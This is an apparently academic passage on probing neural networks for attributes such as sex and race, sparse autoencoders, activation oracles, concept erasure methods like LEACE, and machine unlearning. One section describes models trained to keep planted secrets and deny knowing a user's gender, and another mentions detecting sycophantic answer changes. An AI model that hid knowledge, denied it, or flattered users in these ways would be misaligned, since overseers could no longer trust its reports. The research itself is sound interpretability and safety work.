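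A statistically significant shift can still be small. With 1,000 patients in each of two groups, a gap of about 6 percentage points is enough for p < 0.05 before any correction for multiple tests. Someone who used such a gap to guess a patient's group would be right only 53% of the time.

A network can encode an attribute even when a plot of its activations shows no clear pattern. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) studied six networks trained to match X-rays with radiologists' reports. PCA plots coloured by sex, race and age showed no clear pattern. But small neural-network probes predicted race from the same activations with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the network, and sex with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.97. In MedImageInsight, one of the six, even a linear probe reached 0.98 for sex.

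PCA can miss an attribute that a linear probe decodes easily, because PCA ranks directions by variance, regardless of its cause. Suppose a layer's activations vary along three directions, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and about 1. Men lie near −1 and women near +1 on the third direction, and the other two are unrelated to sex. A plot of the first two directions shows men and women thoroughly mixed. A linear probe separates them almost perfectly by using the third, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

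Clustering algorithms, which group nearby inputs without using labels, have a similar weakness. Sourget and colleagues also predicted each patient's race from the patients with the most similar activations. The AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.62, so patients were barely closer to others of the same race than to patients of other races. A clustering algorithm would probably not have found racial groups in any of these networks.

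### Distances between groups

A probe that identifies every group perfectly still leaves open which groups the network represents as similar. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, addresses this by comparing two tables of distances. The researcher averages the activations for each of n groups and calculates the distance D_ij between the averages of groups i and j. A second table, E, contains distances between the same groups from another source, such as a different network, people's judgements or a hypothesis. Each table has n(n−1)/2 distinct distances. The researcher ranks them from smallest to largest within each table and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks:

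ρ = corr(rank(D_ij), rank(E_ij)), over all pairs i < j

A value of 1 means that the pairs are in the same order in both tables. The following invented example has four groups and two networks.

| Pair of groups | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Young women, old women | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Young men, old men | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Young women, young men | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Old women, old men | 3.0 | 1.0 |
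| Young women, old men | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Old women, young men | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If patients vary little within each group, a probe can assign every patient to the right group in both networks, even though network A separates patients mainly by sex and network B mainly by age. To test for this difference, a researcher can set E_ij to 0 when groups i and j are of the same sex and to 1 when they are of different sexes. The rank correlation is then 0.87 for network A and 0 for network B.

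The two networks can have different numbers of activations, because both tables list distances between the same pairs of groups. The second table can also come from a source other than a network. When Robbani searched Mistral-7B's attention heads, the second set of distances came from survey answers.

The method needs a fair number of groups. Four groups can be matched with four others in only 24 ways, so a test that shuffles the matching cannot give a p-value below about 0.04. The distances also reflect whatever differs most between the groups, which may be the hospital's equipment rather than the patients.

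Sourget and colleagues compared group averages one dimension at a time, rather than calculating such correlations. The difference between the average X-ray and the average written report lay mostly in a few dimensions. The differences between women and men, Black and White patients, and the youngest and oldest adults were much smaller and more evenly spread. They conclude that correcting a bias between groups may require changes across the whole representation.

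### Single neurons

A sparse probe tests whether a few activations are enough to read an attribute. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes that could give non-zero weights to at most k neurons, the units that each output one activation. Trying every set of neurons is impractical even when k is five, because a layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 8 × 10¹⁷ such sets. A common shortcut is to take the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the attribute. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the leading candidates.

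One study tested seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights for more than 100 features, including the sex and occupation of people mentioned in the text. Some features of the wider context, such as whether a passage is Python code, appeared to have dedicated neurons in the middle layers. In the early layers, a single neuron often responded to many unrelated phrases, and the models represented compounds such as "social security" with combinations of these neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

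A sparse probe's errors can show that a neuron does not quite match the researcher's category. If a neuron chosen for "French text" almost never responds to other languages but misses much of the French, it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns. If it responds to all the French but also to a lot of other text, it may represent something broader or several unrelated things. A probe that combines thousands of activations can hide such mismatches.

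The choice of negative examples also affects which neuron scores best. If a researcher compares politicians' names with random words, the best neuron may respond to people in general. If the researcher compares them with the names of other people, the best neuron may respond to anything political.

### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the features that share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give the typical form, written here with h for the activations:

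z = σ(Wᵀh + b), ĥ = Dz

W, b and D are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. Training, which needs no labels, brings the rebuilt activations ĥ close to h while keeping only a few latents active at a time. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model describe those texts.

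Latents usually far outnumber dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Costa and Tolooshams point out that an overlap has an effect only when both latents are active on the same input. For instance, an overlap between a latent for women and one for nursing would matter only in texts that activate both.

If latents correspond to meaningful features, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, using activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained on the ordinary activations.

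To keep the comparison fair, the researchers picked the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without them. With plenty of data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes also didn't improve the average score when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they did not help when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French.

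An earlier study found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such an advantage. When they let the autoencoder probe use the whole text but limited the standard probes to the last token, the autoencoder probe outperformed them on 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the comparison included a better standard probe that also used the whole text.

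The latents were more useful for understanding the data. In a task that asked whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a text, a single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The dataset was flawed because the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe could also have led the researchers to this flaw. When they ran a logistic regression for the task over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

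Automatic descriptions of latents also need checking. The best latent for recognising Italian places had an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The best latent for telling whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women. This works for the task, but someone searching the descriptions for "male" would have missed it.

### Tracing a probe's score

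Instead of looking for latents that could replace a probe, a researcher can trace which features produced its score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, do this with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder approximates what one part of a layer adds to the activations as a sum of features:

output ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + constant

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i on this input and dᵢ is its direction. A linear probe with weights θ gives the score θ·h, so a feature that feeds directly into the probed layer contributes fᵢ(θ·dᵢ) to that score. The method then works backwards to the earlier features that activated this one, producing a graph of contributions for a single text.

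Palit and colleagues traced probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small language models. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for strong swear words and slurs, which suggests that the probe depends heavily on individual words. In the sentiment graphs, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 texts but was almost equally active for positive and negative ones, so it seemed to detect the kind of text rather than its sentiment. One of the main features behind the truthfulness score responded to place names, which were common in the dataset's false statements. A probe's accuracy would not reveal which features it depends on. The researchers did not trace probes for demographic attributes, but the same method could show whether a probe for applicants' sex depends on the names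 of sports or colleges.

They also tested the graphs by switching features off. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the features that appeared only in the graph for the toxicity score cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Switching off those that appeared only in the graph for the next token changed that token every time but lowered the toxicity score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, switching off the probe's features did not change the truthfulness score.

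Part of this separation is built into the method, which selects features for their contribution to one result and then checks that result. The experiment also measured effects only on the next token, and a feature with no effect there might affect a later sentence. The transcoder limits the accuracy of the graphs, because it may merge two features or miss one.

### Describing activations in words

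All of these methods leave a person to interpret numbers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "Is the user a woman?". Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in front of the question and, after the copy's second layer, add an activation vector v from the original model to the activations h at each placeholder:

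h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so vectors from different layers have a comparable effect. The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. A user can then ask the oracle about a new attribute without labelling any examples of it.

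Oracles answer fluently whether or not they are right, so researchers need to test them on questions with known answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created such test cases by training language models to keep secrets. They trained one set of models on questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender. For each model, all the answers suited the same gender, and further examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. They trained other models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, or to follow coded instructions without revealing them.

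A planted secret is a useful test because the researchers know the right answer and can confirm that the model has learned it. They asked new questions whose answers depended on the user's gender, and the trained models did far better than the original, which performed at or near chance. The original model also serves as a control. Tools that helped reveal the user's gender in the trained models did not help with the original. And because the conversation never mentions the user's gender, a tool cannot succeed just by recovering the text.

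An ordinary probe would be of little use here because each model treats every user as the same gender, so there are no contrasting examples to train the probe on.

Cywiński and colleagues gave the output of each tool to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret. One tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer to see which words score highest. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders generally improved the guesses, and lists of words helped more than descriptions of latents. But for the user's gender and the coded instructions, the most successful methods manipulated the conversation so that the model revealed the secret, without using activations. These methods worked more than 90% of the time.

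Karvonen and colleagues then tried activation oracles on the same kinds of models. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also identified the user's gender more accurately than those methods, but results on this task can depend heavily on training settings. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and a version trained on only one of the three kinds of examples was right 91% of the time with the best learning rate and 65% with the next best.

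These success rates may not carry over to attributes that a model picks up in ordinary training. The planted secret is a single fact, the same for every user, learned in one round of training on a narrow task. A model that reads résumés instead infers each applicant's sex from clues, and its representation changes from one applicant to the next. Cywiński and colleagues note that secrets that arise more naturally may be more spread out and harder to extract. Training can also make the test too easy. In an early version of their work, they had not mixed ordinary conversations into the training data for the gender and secret-word models, and the models' activations were so strongly biased towards the secret that the tools worked unrealistically well.

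In a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional characters, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a character's name. The oracles for three openly available models correctly answered about 14% of questions on facts such as favourite food or country of origin, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The models trained on the biographies answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly. An oracle's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned a private fact.

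### When a description is right for the wrong reason

An oracle can also give a correct answer without finding it in the activations. It may reconstruct the nearby text from them and then reason about that text, a problem known as text inversion. If a résumé mentions a women's football team, the oracle could recover those words and infer the applicant's sex itself, so its answer would not show that the original model had made that inference.

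In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested whether an oracle's answers change when the words are identical but the model's activations differ. They used 54 short passages from a model's reasoning about maths problems. Each passage appeared twice, once when the problem contained all the necessary information and once when something was missing. The oracle gave the same answer both times for 53 of the 54 passages. In another test, the oracle had to detect when a model had changed its answer to suit the user. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a plain probe, although the probe's figure is probably too high because the researchers scored it on its own training data.

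Some poor results come from how researchers score the answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on the Qwen models often answer "no" regardless of the question. On a similar test, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but the probability it gave to "yes" separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83.

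Bauer and colleagues also reduced the number of false statements by asking each question ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% for single attempts to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of the cases. Oracles they trained specifically for several narrow tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes. A probe remains the better choice for an attribute that a researcher can name and label.

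Verbal descriptions are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained two models together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions also included user traits that the conversation implied, such as gender or occupation.

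The descriptions also contain many false details. A description of a text about Korean history may name a source that the text never mentions. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

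Despite these errors, the method helped explain why an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly called the user a native Russian speaker. These references began before the message mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Someone using a probe would first have had to suspect that the model was guessing users' native languages. The descriptions led the researchers to look for a cause in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language.

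## Does a probe at chance level show that the attribute is gone?

A probe can do no better than guessing even when the attribute is still in the network, so a chance-level result does not prove that the attribute is gone. Developers who have tried to remove an attribute usually rely on this result as evidence that it is absent.

### A fresh probe after adversarial training

Adversarial training removes an attribute by training a network against a probe. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on networks that process tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of activations. One classifier used this list to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, used the same list to predict the author's race, gender or age. Training improved both classifiers, but it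 also adjusted the encoder to make the first classifier's task easier and the adversary's harder. It made the adversary's task harder by reversing the sign of the corrections that passed from the adversary back to the encoder.

The groups were equally large, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. After 50 rounds of training on sentiment, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy and the new probe with 56.0%. The results for all four combinations were as follows:

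| Main task | Attribute | Probe accuracy without adversarial training (%) | Fresh probe after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed about half of the signal for race in the sentiment network, but little of the signal for gender or age. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the probe's accuracy for race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. (The race labels came from an algorithm that used the author's location and choice of words, so they partly reflect dialect.)

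An accuracy of 56% per tweet can be a serious leak if many tweets come from one person. A majority vote over 101 tweets would be right about 89% of the time if the errors were independent. Errors on one author's tweets are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

The adversary probably failed partly because the activations changed at every training step, whereas the new probe could learn from fixed ones. Elazar and Goldberg also found rarer words in the tweets for which the new probes consistently predicted the author's race correctly. They suggest that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to lose their association with one group. Larger adversaries and stronger penalties helped in some cases, but not for race in the sentiment network. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new probe's accuracy in that case to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder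 no longer learned the main task.

### Removing one direction

A simpler approach deletes a direction from the activations. Developers had applied it to word vectors by taking the difference between "he" and "she" as the gender direction and removing it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". A related method trained the vectors to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that both methods left most of the gender information in place. The vector for "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

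Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most strongly associated with men and the 500 most strongly associated with women in the original vectors. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the altered vectors for these words into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words after the first method and 85.6% after the second. A nonlinear classifier, trained on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested on 4,000 others, was correct for 88.9% of the test words after the first method and 96.5% after the second. Words with weaker associations would probably be harder to classify.

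The remaining information was largely linear. K-means assigns each point to the nearer of two cluster centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. A weighted sum could therefore have separated the words just as well, using directions other than the one the developers had removed.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced, removes such directions one after another:

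1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and call its weights w.
2. Replace every list of activations h with h − (w·h / w·w)w, which has no component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until a new classifier can only guess.

An invented example with two activations shows why one round of deletion is not enough. Women average +1 on both activations and men average −1. Within each group, the activations are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The best linear classifier gives the first activation nine times as much weight as the second, because the first is less noisy, and classifies 85% of people correctly. Deleting the classifier's direction removes most of the first activation but little of the second. The groups still differ on the second, so a new classifier is right for 62% of people.

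A better choice is to delete the direction from the men's average to the women's. Both groups then have the same average, and one deletion is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) calls this mean projection and compares it with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. Mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP did better on one test of gender associations.

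### LEACE and equal averages

Linear guardedness means that no weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, predicts the attribute with a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when all groups have the same average activations. The proof covers every convex loss, including the cross-entropy used to train logistic regression.

The first half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average activations, a linear probe does no better than a constant prediction. With a convex loss, replacing all the predictions for a group with their average never increases the expected loss. For a linear probe, this average is the prediction at the group's average activations, which in this case is the same for every group.

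The second half shows that they are necessary. Take two groups with averages μ₁ and μ₀, of which the first makes up a share p of the population. Start with a logistic regression that ignores the activations and always predicts p. The slope of its cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the averages differ, the slope is not zero, and a small step towards μ₁ − μ₀ makes the predictions better than a constant.

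Many transformations equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared change. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

LEACE first centres the activations by subtracting their overall average, μ. The matrix W then rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the component of the rescaled activations that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ converts that component back to the original scale. LEACE then subtracts it from the original activations.

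For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − s(h)δ, where s(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The vector δ is the difference between the two averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The number s(h) estimates how far an input lies towards one group, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ. In the example with two activations, it subtracts 0.9h₁ + 0.1h₂ from each. The methods compare as follows:

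| Method | Best linear accuracy afterwards (%) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 62 | 2.3 |
| INLP, two rounds | 50 | 12.0 |
| Mean projection | 50 | 7.0 |
| LEACE | 50 | 3.8 |

Two rounds of INLP delete everything, because there are only two directions. A real layer has hundreds, so each round does less damage.

### Testing on the data used for erasure

LEACE makes the averages exactly equal only for the people whose data the developer used to calculate them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic regression fitted to the same erased activations must output a constant. Its AUROC on those data is therefore 0.5 for any network and any attribute, so the result is no evidence that the erasure works on anyone else. Rerunning an old probe after deleting its own direction is equally uninformative, because w·h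 is then zero for every input.

For new people, the two groups' averages differ slightly because of sampling error, and a probe can combine these small differences across a layer's many activations. Suppose a developer fits LEACE to 768 activations from 10,000 people in two equal groups, and the activations are normally distributed with the same spread in both. The best possible linear probe would be right for about 61% of new people, or about 53% if the developer had used 100,000 people.

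Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, therefore used separate data to fit the eraser, train the probe and test it. In one experiment, they tried to remove speakers' identities from HuBERT, a speech model. A linear probe on the original activations identified which of 40 people was speaking with 79.9% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for always choosing the most common speaker. When they fitted LEACE to the probe's training data, the probe's accuracy on other recordings of the same speakers fell to 2.7%. When they fitted it to data from 40 other speakers, accuracy fell only to 54.4%.

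Fitting LEACE to 1,172 speakers and removing the same number of dimensions lowered accuracy only to 39.7%. Removing 700 of the 768 dimensions lowered it to 3.7%, but raised the error rate for recognising speech sounds from about 12% to 37%. A hospital that fits an eraser to its current patients could face a similar problem with future patients, although erasing a two-valued attribute such as sex should generalise more easily than erasing identity.

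### Copies outside the deleted part

An attribute can also survive because other directions encoded it besides the deleted one. Naowarat and colleagues measure this with two scores. Retention is the accuracy of a probe trained only on the part of the activations that a method identifies as holding the attribute, and leakage is the accuracy of a probe trained only on the rest. If the identified part holds all the information, retention is high and leakage is at chance level.

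They applied this to gender in the language model BERT, using short biographies of people in 28 professions. A linear probe on all the activations predicted gender with 99.1% accuracy, and always choosing the larger group would be right for 53.5%. Each method picked out a single direction:

| Direction chosen by | Retention (%) | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 |
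| Chance | 60.3 | 99.1 |

So logistic regression and LEACE found different parts of BERT's activations that each predict gender almost perfectly. Deleting the direction that logistic regression uses barely changes a new probe's accuracy. As in the example with two activations, logistic regression gives most weight to the combination with the least noise, but the averages of the two groups also differ along other directions. High retention therefore does not show that a researcher has found the only place where a network encodes gender.

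LEACE left far less information, but its leakage on new biographies was still five percentage points above guessing. With a version of BERT trained further to predict professions, leakage rose to 68.5%, even though gender was slightly harder to predict from all the activations than before.

### Information that a linear probe cannot use

LEACE equalises the groups' average activations but leaves other differences between them. For example, if one group's activations form a ring around the other's, both groups can have the same average, and logistic regression then does no better than a constant guess.

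Even a weighted sum with a cut-off can sometimes separate groups that have the same average. Suppose one activation is +1 for 90% of men and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of women and +9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, but guessing "man" whenever the activation is positive is right for 90% of people. Linear guardedness does not rule this out, because it concerns convex losses, and the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

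A later layer can also make such information linearly decodable again, as in the earlier example where a layer multiplied two activations. *LEACE* therefore applies its eraser at every layer of a language model in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used nonlinear probes to measure how much information earlier erasers had left in BERT's activations. The erasers included INLP and several designed to resist nonlinear probes. The researchers tried to recover gender from biographies and race from tweets. For each eraser, they ran three small neural networks and seven support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, and reported the highest accuracy. Even with the best earlier eraser, this accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending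 on the dataset and on whether BERT had been trained further.

Their own eraser, Obliviator, reduces a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). To estimate it from n people, one fills in two tables. K_ij records how similar the activations of persons i and j are, for instance from 1 for identical lists down to almost 0 for very different ones, and L_ij records how similar their attributes are. After shifting each table so that every row and column averages zero, one multiplies matching entries and takes the average:

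HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large if people with similar activations tend to share the attribute. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC for the whole population is zero only if the activations and the attribute are statistically independent, in which case no probe could predict the attribute from the activations alone better than chance. An estimate from a sample doesn't guarantee this, because it can miss fine patterns.

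Obliviator alternates between two steps. The first trains a small neural network to transform the activations so that their HSIC with the attribute falls while their HSIC with the original activations, and with the main-task labels if available, stays high. The second selects functions of the new activations that are uncorrelated with the attribute and preserve as much of the wanted information as possible. The outputs of these functions become the input to the next round.

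Obliviator brought the probes close to chance on all three datasets, but it often lowered accuracy on the main task. The drop was much larger when the attribute and the task were related. In one experiment on tweets, the researchers reduced accuracy in predicting race to 55%. When both sentiments were equally common in the two racial groups, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

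How much other information is lost when an attribute is erased depends partly on the method. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress the activations and a decoder to rebuild them. The decoder also receives the attribute, so the encoder does not need to preserve it, and a penalty based on HSIC discourages the encoder from doing so. They tested this on BERT activations for biographies. When gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, near chance, probes on the erased activations still predicted the person's profession with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them.

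Simai and colleagues also prove that nothing about the attribute remains if the erased activations are independent of it, and that nothing else is lost if the decoder rebuilds the original activations perfectly. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the activations, which is unlikely for gender and profession. Ordinary training does not guarantee either condition, so users still need to probe the erased activations.

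Even a nonlinear probe can fail to learn information that is present. In one test, Akbari and colleagues used a single, larger neural network as the eraser instead of their repeated procedure. Their neural-network probes then scored at chance, but a support vector machine reached about 80%, so the information was still there. After the researchers reduced the number of activations, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

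An attribute can be undetectable from the activations alone and still be readable to someone who has other information. In an example from He and colleagues, suppose half of patients are female and half of each sex have a disease. An activation is 1 if a patient is female or has the disease, but not both, and 0 otherwise. No probe can predict sex from this activation better than chance, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work it out with certainty. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that signs of a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE had removed the overall linear signal.

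### The same attribute in another vector

Removing an attribute from one of a language model's activation vectors may leave it in the others. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied this in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to summarise hospital stays. A hospital might keep or share one vector per patient record for later searches or analysis. The researchers examined two candidates for this vector, the activations at the prompt's last token and the average of the activations over all its tokens. They trained probes to predict which of five racial groups the hospital had recorded for the patient. The groups were equally large in the test, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

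SurfaceLoRA trains a small set of additional weights in the model with the same kind of reversed signal that Elazar and Goldberg used. The adversary reads only the last-token vector. Race was already hard to predict from this vector before this training, with an accuracy of about 0.23. Afterwards, logistic regression reached 0.203 and a small neural network 0.206. Both kinds of probe could still predict race from the averaged vector with an accuracy of 0.27 to 0.33, about as well as before.

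The averaged vector probably reveals more because it combines weak clues from many parts of the record. When the researchers applied the adversary to this vector instead, the best version still allowed an accuracy of 0.308. The summaries also contained clues. A classifier that read only the text predicted race with an accuracy of 0.299 on generated summaries and 0.298 on summaries from the original hospital records.

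The success with the last-token vector was small and unstable. The 95% confidence interval for logistic regression was 0.188 to 0.219. A model trained without the reversed signal, for 2,000 steps instead of 1,200, scored 0.230, with an interval of 0.214 to 0.247, so the intervals overlap slightly. When the researchers continued SurfaceLoRA's training to 2,000 steps, the neural network's accuracy rose from 0.206 to 0.228. They had chosen the earlier version using separate validation data, as a hospital would have to do, but the result applies only to that version.

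### What a failed probe can support

A probe result at chance level is evidence about one class of probes, one location in the network and one sample of people. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression and a small neural network on 20,000 hospital records. When tested on 2,500 other records, these probes could barely predict recorded race, if at all, from the final layer's last-token vector. A hospital that shares only this vector could use the result to argue that recipients with similar tools and data would learn little about race from it. The hospital could not make the same argument about the averaged vector, or about recipients who also have the summaries.

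The size of the test also limits what a chance-level result can show. If a probe is right for half of 400 people in two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 45% to 55%. That result is compatible with a leak that would become serious if a recipient combined many vectors from the same person. Researchers should therefore report the largest leak that their test could have missed.

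Researchers also need to show that the probe would have found the attribute if it had been there. The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on the activations from before the erasure, with the same number of examples. If that probe also fails, the failure after the erasure is weak evidence that the attribute is gone. Even if it succeeds, the same kind of probe could miss what remains after the erasure, because erasure can leave the attribute in a form that only a different kind of probe detects. It therefore helps to train several kinds of probe from scratch and report the best score, as Akbari and colleagues did.

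Even if the best of several probes performs at chance, someone could still recover the attribute later, because recipients can keep the activations and try new probes for years.

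## Do language models still hold what they were made to forget?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. A developer may need it because someone has asked to have their data deleted, as European data protection law allows, or because the model can reproduce dangerous information. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the unwanted data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this the gold standard but notes that it takes too much computation for modern language models. Developers therefore train the existing model a little further, using a forget set of unwanted data and usually a retain set covering what should be preserved. Gradient ascent and its variants make correct answers about the forget set less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this in a more controlled way,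 and representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's activations on the forget set.

### Tests that look at answers

The best-known test, TOFU, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget a few. They do the same in MUSE with BBC news articles and material from the Harry Potter books. A third test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, subjects that models learn about in ordinary training.

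Tests of forgetting usually compare the model's answers with the correct ones, so a model can pass by refusing to answer or answering wrongly, even if its activations still contain the information.

Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose decoder recovered the year of Elton John's stag party, prove that this is possible. In its last step, a language model uses a weight matrix W to compute a score for every token from the final hidden state R, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if moving R along some direction v raises all the scores equally, the output stays the same however far R moves. In the theorem, ε is the largest departure from an equal shift when R moves one unit along v.

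The position of R along v consists of an average, μ_S, which depends on the sensitive content S, and random noise with variance τ². The theorem gives two bounds, in which Z is the next token and C is the text so far:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. The lower bound is high if the averages for different contents are far apart compared with the noise, so the hidden state then contains a lot of information about S. The upper bound is low if ε is small, so the next token then reveals little. Suppose μ_S has a variance of 16, the noise has a variance of 1 and ε is 0.01. The hidden state then contains at least 2 bits about S, while the next token reveals at most 0.002 bits. Because ε depends only on the output layer, training can reduce it to zero without changing the earlier layers.

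This shows that suppression without erasure can happen, but not that any unlearning method causes it. The lower bound is also weak evidence of what a model has learned, because a hidden state that identifies the question determines its one right answer, even if the model never learned it. The upper bound avoids this problem by holding the text fixed. The theorem also assumes noise independent of the text, but in a real network the text determines the hidden state exactly.

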